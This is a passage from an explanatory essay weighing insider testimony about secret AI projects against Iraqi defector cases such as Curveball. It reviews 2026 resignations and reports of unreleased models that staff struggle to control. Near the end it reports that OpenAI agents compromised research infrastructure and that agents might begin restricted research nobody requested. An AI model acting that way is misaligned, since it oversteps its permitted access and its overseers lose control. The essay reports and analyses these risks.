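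The sources seem to have been right that OpenAI had a project that improved its models' reasoning. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that the project was real. In 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and that September the company released o1, a model that reasons at length and that news reports linked to Strawberry. The claim that the discovery threatened humanity remained a prediction. The suggestion that it contributed to Altman's dismissal is doubtful, because a law firm's review found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, although the public has only OpenAI's summary.

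Two people who resigned in 2026 warned about how companies behaved, but did not report hidden programs. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the competitive pressure they faced, but did not call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

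Hubinger's agreement carries some weight because it was embarrassing for his employer, Anthropic. It confirms that serious people inside the company shared Coxon's fear, but it does not establish how likely the catastrophe is, since both men may have relied on the same arguments.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he was well placed to see how the company prepared them. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing problems guaranteed periodic failures. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its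 safety practices. An investigator could check how much time the company had allowed for particular safety tests, but whether its culture is broken is partly a matter of judgement.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies. The sources said that the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that researchers were struggling to control the unreleased models, and that executives might put profit before safety.

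The claim about stronger models has good support, because both companies had already published mathematical results from unreleased models. The claim about control depends more on the sources, though leaders of both companies had publicly voiced similar worries. The claim about executives is a prediction. There are more than two dozen sources, but colleagues in the same debates may have heard the same accounts of the same tests, so a reader would need to know how many had seen the results themselves.

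OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied that stronger models existed, and keeping them unreleased broke no treaty. These cases show that some AI company staff will speak out when their work is legal and the likely penalty is losing a job, but they are weak evidence that someone in a secret state project would risk prison.

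### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Some objects in Iraq's biological program had no innocent use, so a witness who saw a worker fill a warhead with anthrax would have had little doubt about its purpose. The line between permitted and restricted AI research would be less obvious, and the 2025 draft would let a treaty body move it. An engineer could describe a lab's experiments accurately and still be wrong to say they broke the rules. Inspectors would need evidence of what the lab had done and a ruling on what the rules were at the time.

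AI agents might also break the rules without a human order. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Unlike a fermenter used to make anthrax, an agent told broadly to improve a model might begin restricted research that nobody had requested. Evidence that the work took place would therefore be a weaker sign of what the leaders intended than it was in Iraq.

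The evidence would also go out of date faster. Mahdi Obeidi's buried centrifuge parts were still useful after 12 years, while a lab can give a cluster new work within days. An engineer who left six months ago could be right about what the cluster did then but badly out of date about what it does now. But an engineer could carry out more records on a small drive than the locked chicken house held. Modern AI could also help someone forge logs without a mistake like the impossible date in the Niger documents. The only good protection is to compare the logs with records the insider could not have changed.

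Kamel was valuable partly because a weakened Iraq panicked over what he might reveal. China or the United States would be under much less pressure. Either might respond to a defection by deleting records and denying everything, which would leave investigators far more dependent on the insider's own account.

Wrongly believing an insider could have serious consequences, as it did with Curveball. The 2025 draft would let countries take "Protective Actions", possibly pre-emptive ones, if they had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Calling Curveball "credible" misled readers, so a treaty that used the word would need to define it and require evidence of the prohibited purpose as well as of the cluster. The draft also sets deadlines in hours and days because AI develops so quickly, which would leave far less time to discover a mistake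 than the CIA needed with Curveball.
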